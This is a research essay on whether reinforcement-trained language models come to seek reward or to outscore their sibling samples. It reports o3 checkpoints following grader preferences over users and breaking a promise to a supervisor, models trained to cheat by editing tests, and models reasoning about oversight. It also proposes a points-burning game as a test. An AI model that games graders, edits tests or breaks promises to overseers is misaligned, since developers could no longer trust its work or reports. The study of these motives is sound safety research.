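Researchers have begun to test whether models pursue reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders and observed whether the models' behavior changed accordingly.

They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of Python code and users who preferred the alternative, and the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy will write in its grader's preferred style if it follows the grader, and in the other style if it follows users. The documents have to set the grader against users because a model trained only on documents about the grader's preference might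 infer that users shared it.

The main tests used four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training. The training run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly than the early ones. When the documents instead put users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law in conflict with one another, the results changed comparatively little during training.

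Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

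Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood had trained on coding tasks, where both learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

These results are good evidence that training can make behavior depend more on beliefs about the grader, but the trend over training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The method also failed part of a check on models trained to please a known party. On three of four sets of tasks, a model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, not to the measurement.

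A model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) found that o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight as its capabilities training went on. On a test that tempts a model to falsify records, such reasoning appeared in 54.9% of samples late in that training but 2.7% in the released model. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or stopped writing this reasoning down.

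The checkpoints also increasingly used the word "scoreboard" for something outside the scenario. OpenAI describes the word as a term for feedback and oversight, not for a ranking against other samples.

None of these studies measured how a model responds to other samples' rewards. A model that wanted to beat its group would try to satisfy the grader, so it too would shift toward whatever it believed the grader preferred.

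### Why the two motives act alike

Suppose a model can approach a coding task in three ways, with average rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the other samples in its group average 0.7. A model that wants a high reward chooses the first approach. So does a model that wants the largest lead over the other samples, because the three leads are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.5. If the other samples averaged 0.3, every lead would be 0.4 larger and the choice would stay the same.

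In general, let $\rho(a)$ be the average reward of approach $a$ and $m$ the average reward of the other samples. With isolated samples, $m$ doesn't depend on $a$, so

$$\arg\max_a\,[\rho(a)-m]=\arg\max_a\,\rho(a).$$

A model answering in isolation cannot change the other samples' scores, so wanting to outscore them leads to the same answers as wanting a high score. A baseline is harmless in the algorithm's updates for the same reason. Since the same answers produce the same rewards and updates, training on isolated samples cannot favor one motive over the other through the behavior they produce. A model that wants to do the task as its developers intended may also act the same way, provided the grader rewards what they intended.

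The argument assumes that a model treats the other samples' scores as fixed. A model might instead reason that the other samples come from the same policy and will take whatever approach it takes. Its expected lead would then be zero for every approach, so wanting to outscore the others would give it no reason to prefer good work to bad. Training would favor a model that didn't reason this way, or one that wanted a high reward, over this one.

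Wanting a high reward and wanting to outscore other samples lead to different choices when one sample can lower another's reward by giving up some of its own. Only a model that wants to outscore the others would do this, and only if the other sample loses more. Training would then reinforce one of the two choices, depending on the baseline, as in the disk example.

Isolated training doesn't reward spite, but this doesn't prove that a model lacks a motive to outscore other samples, and it isn't evidence that the model has one. Which motive a model acquires would depend on what it already knew and how it reasoned, and perhaps on which motive is simpler to learn.

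### Scores the model doesn't see

A policy normally cannot tell whether it is ahead, because the rewards come only after it has written its answers (*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, 2026). A model that wanted to beat its group would have to guess how well the other samples usually do, unless isolation failed and the samples could communicate.

Being unable to see the other samples doesn't rule out a motive to outscore them. The policy doesn't see its own reward while it writes either, and the o3 checkpoints still adapted to what they believed about the grader.

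Still, it makes a relative motive less likely than reward-seeking. A coding task often contains clues to what the grader checks, such as a folder of tests, and a model that uses them can score better. The task usually contains no clues about the other samples. Even if a model knew their scores, it couldn't use them to get a higher reward, so training would be unlikely to strengthen thoughts about them.

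### When wanting to win means gambling

The equation covers a model that wants the largest *average* lead. A model that wants first place may take different risks. Suppose a safe approach always earns 0.6, and a gamble earns 1.0 with probability 0.3 and 0.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.44. If the other seven samples in a group all use the safe approach, using it too only ties with them, while the gamble takes sole first place 30% of the time. A model that cares only about sole first place will therefore gamble, even though the safe approach earns more reward on average.

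Training can therefore affect these two motives differently even when the samples are isolated. If the algorithm subtracts the average of the other samples, the gamble's average advantage is 0.44 − 0.6 = −0.16, and training discourages it. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change that here, because the gamble loses more often than it wins. Where the division does favor responses that win often, as in groups of two, it would suit a model that wants to finish ahead.

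With right-or-wrong rewards, which are common in GRPO training, this difference disappears. A right answer never ranks below a wrong one, so whether a model wants a high rank or a high reward, its best strategy is to choose the approach most likely to be right.

If a model liked to gamble, that would be weak evidence that it wanted to outscore other samples. Redwood Research notes that clipping limits reinforcement and so may favor models that care about reward only up to a point. These models would turn down some gambles with a high average reward, even though they had no interest in other samples.

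### A game in which harm has a price

A direct test would let a trained model give up some of its own points to lower another player's score. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes a game that needs little change. Two players start with 100 points each, and one of the model's options is to give up 6 points to remove 30 from its partner. The test would drop the original first stage, in which the model gives its partner 50 points and gets nothing back, because a model that then removes points may be punishing the partner.

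Economists have long used a similar design, the Money Burning Game, to study people. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could spend 20 tokens, half of what they had, to destroy another person's bonus of 100, knowing that nobody would profit.

Offering a model several trades, one at a time, would separate a wish for a lead from other motives:

| Change in own score | Change in the other's score | Wants a high score | Wants a large lead | Wants a high total |
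|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −30 | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| −6 | −3 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| +6 | −30 | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| −6 | +30 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

The trade in the first row is the main test. A model that also accepted the trade in the second row would be giving up some of its lead to do harm, so it would have to be confused or hostile for some other reason. The prompt shouldn't state that the higher score wins, because a model might then give up points just to follow the rules of the game.

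To find out whether the training method matters, developers would train copies of one model on isolated tasks in three ways. Some copies would be trained with a group average as the baseline, some with a critic, and some on the group's total reward with a baseline from outside the group. Without division by the standard deviation, all three methods push the policy in the same direction on average, because in isolated samples the other samples' rewards only add noise to the total. If the copies trained with a group average still burned more points than the rest, the cause would have to be something other than the average update, such as noise or what the model knew about its training.

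A second set of copies would train with the same three methods on tasks where samples can harm one another. On these tasks, the choice of method affects whether training reinforces harming other samples at a loss to oneself. The game would then test whether a model that had learned to fill a shared disk would also give up something of its own to lower a stranger's score, or had learned only to fill disks.

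Each copy needs to be compared with the model it started from, because language models sometimes harm others for no obvious reason, even when doing so lowers their own payoff. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) counted lies that lowered both the model's own payoff and the group's welfare. With five players, the rate of such lies, averaged over six games, ranged from 3% for GPT-5 to 14% for DeepSeek-v3.2. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), some models gave up part of their own payoff to punish the players who had contributed most to a shared pot. They did this in the first round, before they had anything to retaliate for. Misunderstanding the payoffs could produce either result.

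The experiment would also need several training runs for each method. Thousands of games with a single trained model would measure that model precisely, but couldn't show whether the baseline or chance had made it different.

A refusal to burn points would be hard to interpret, since a model might recognize the test and behave well because it expects a grader to approve. The method of Højmark and colleagues could help, with one copy of the trained model reading documents that claim graders count only a player's own points, and another reading documents that claim they count the player's lead over others. A reward-seeker would burn points only in the second case, while a model that wanted the lead for its own sake would burn them in both.

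No published study appears to have compared these training methods on such a game. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* compares baselines, but it measures how policies behave on their training tasks. The Kimi experiment tested a model's views on decision theory after training, but did not test whether the model would give something up to make its twin lose.
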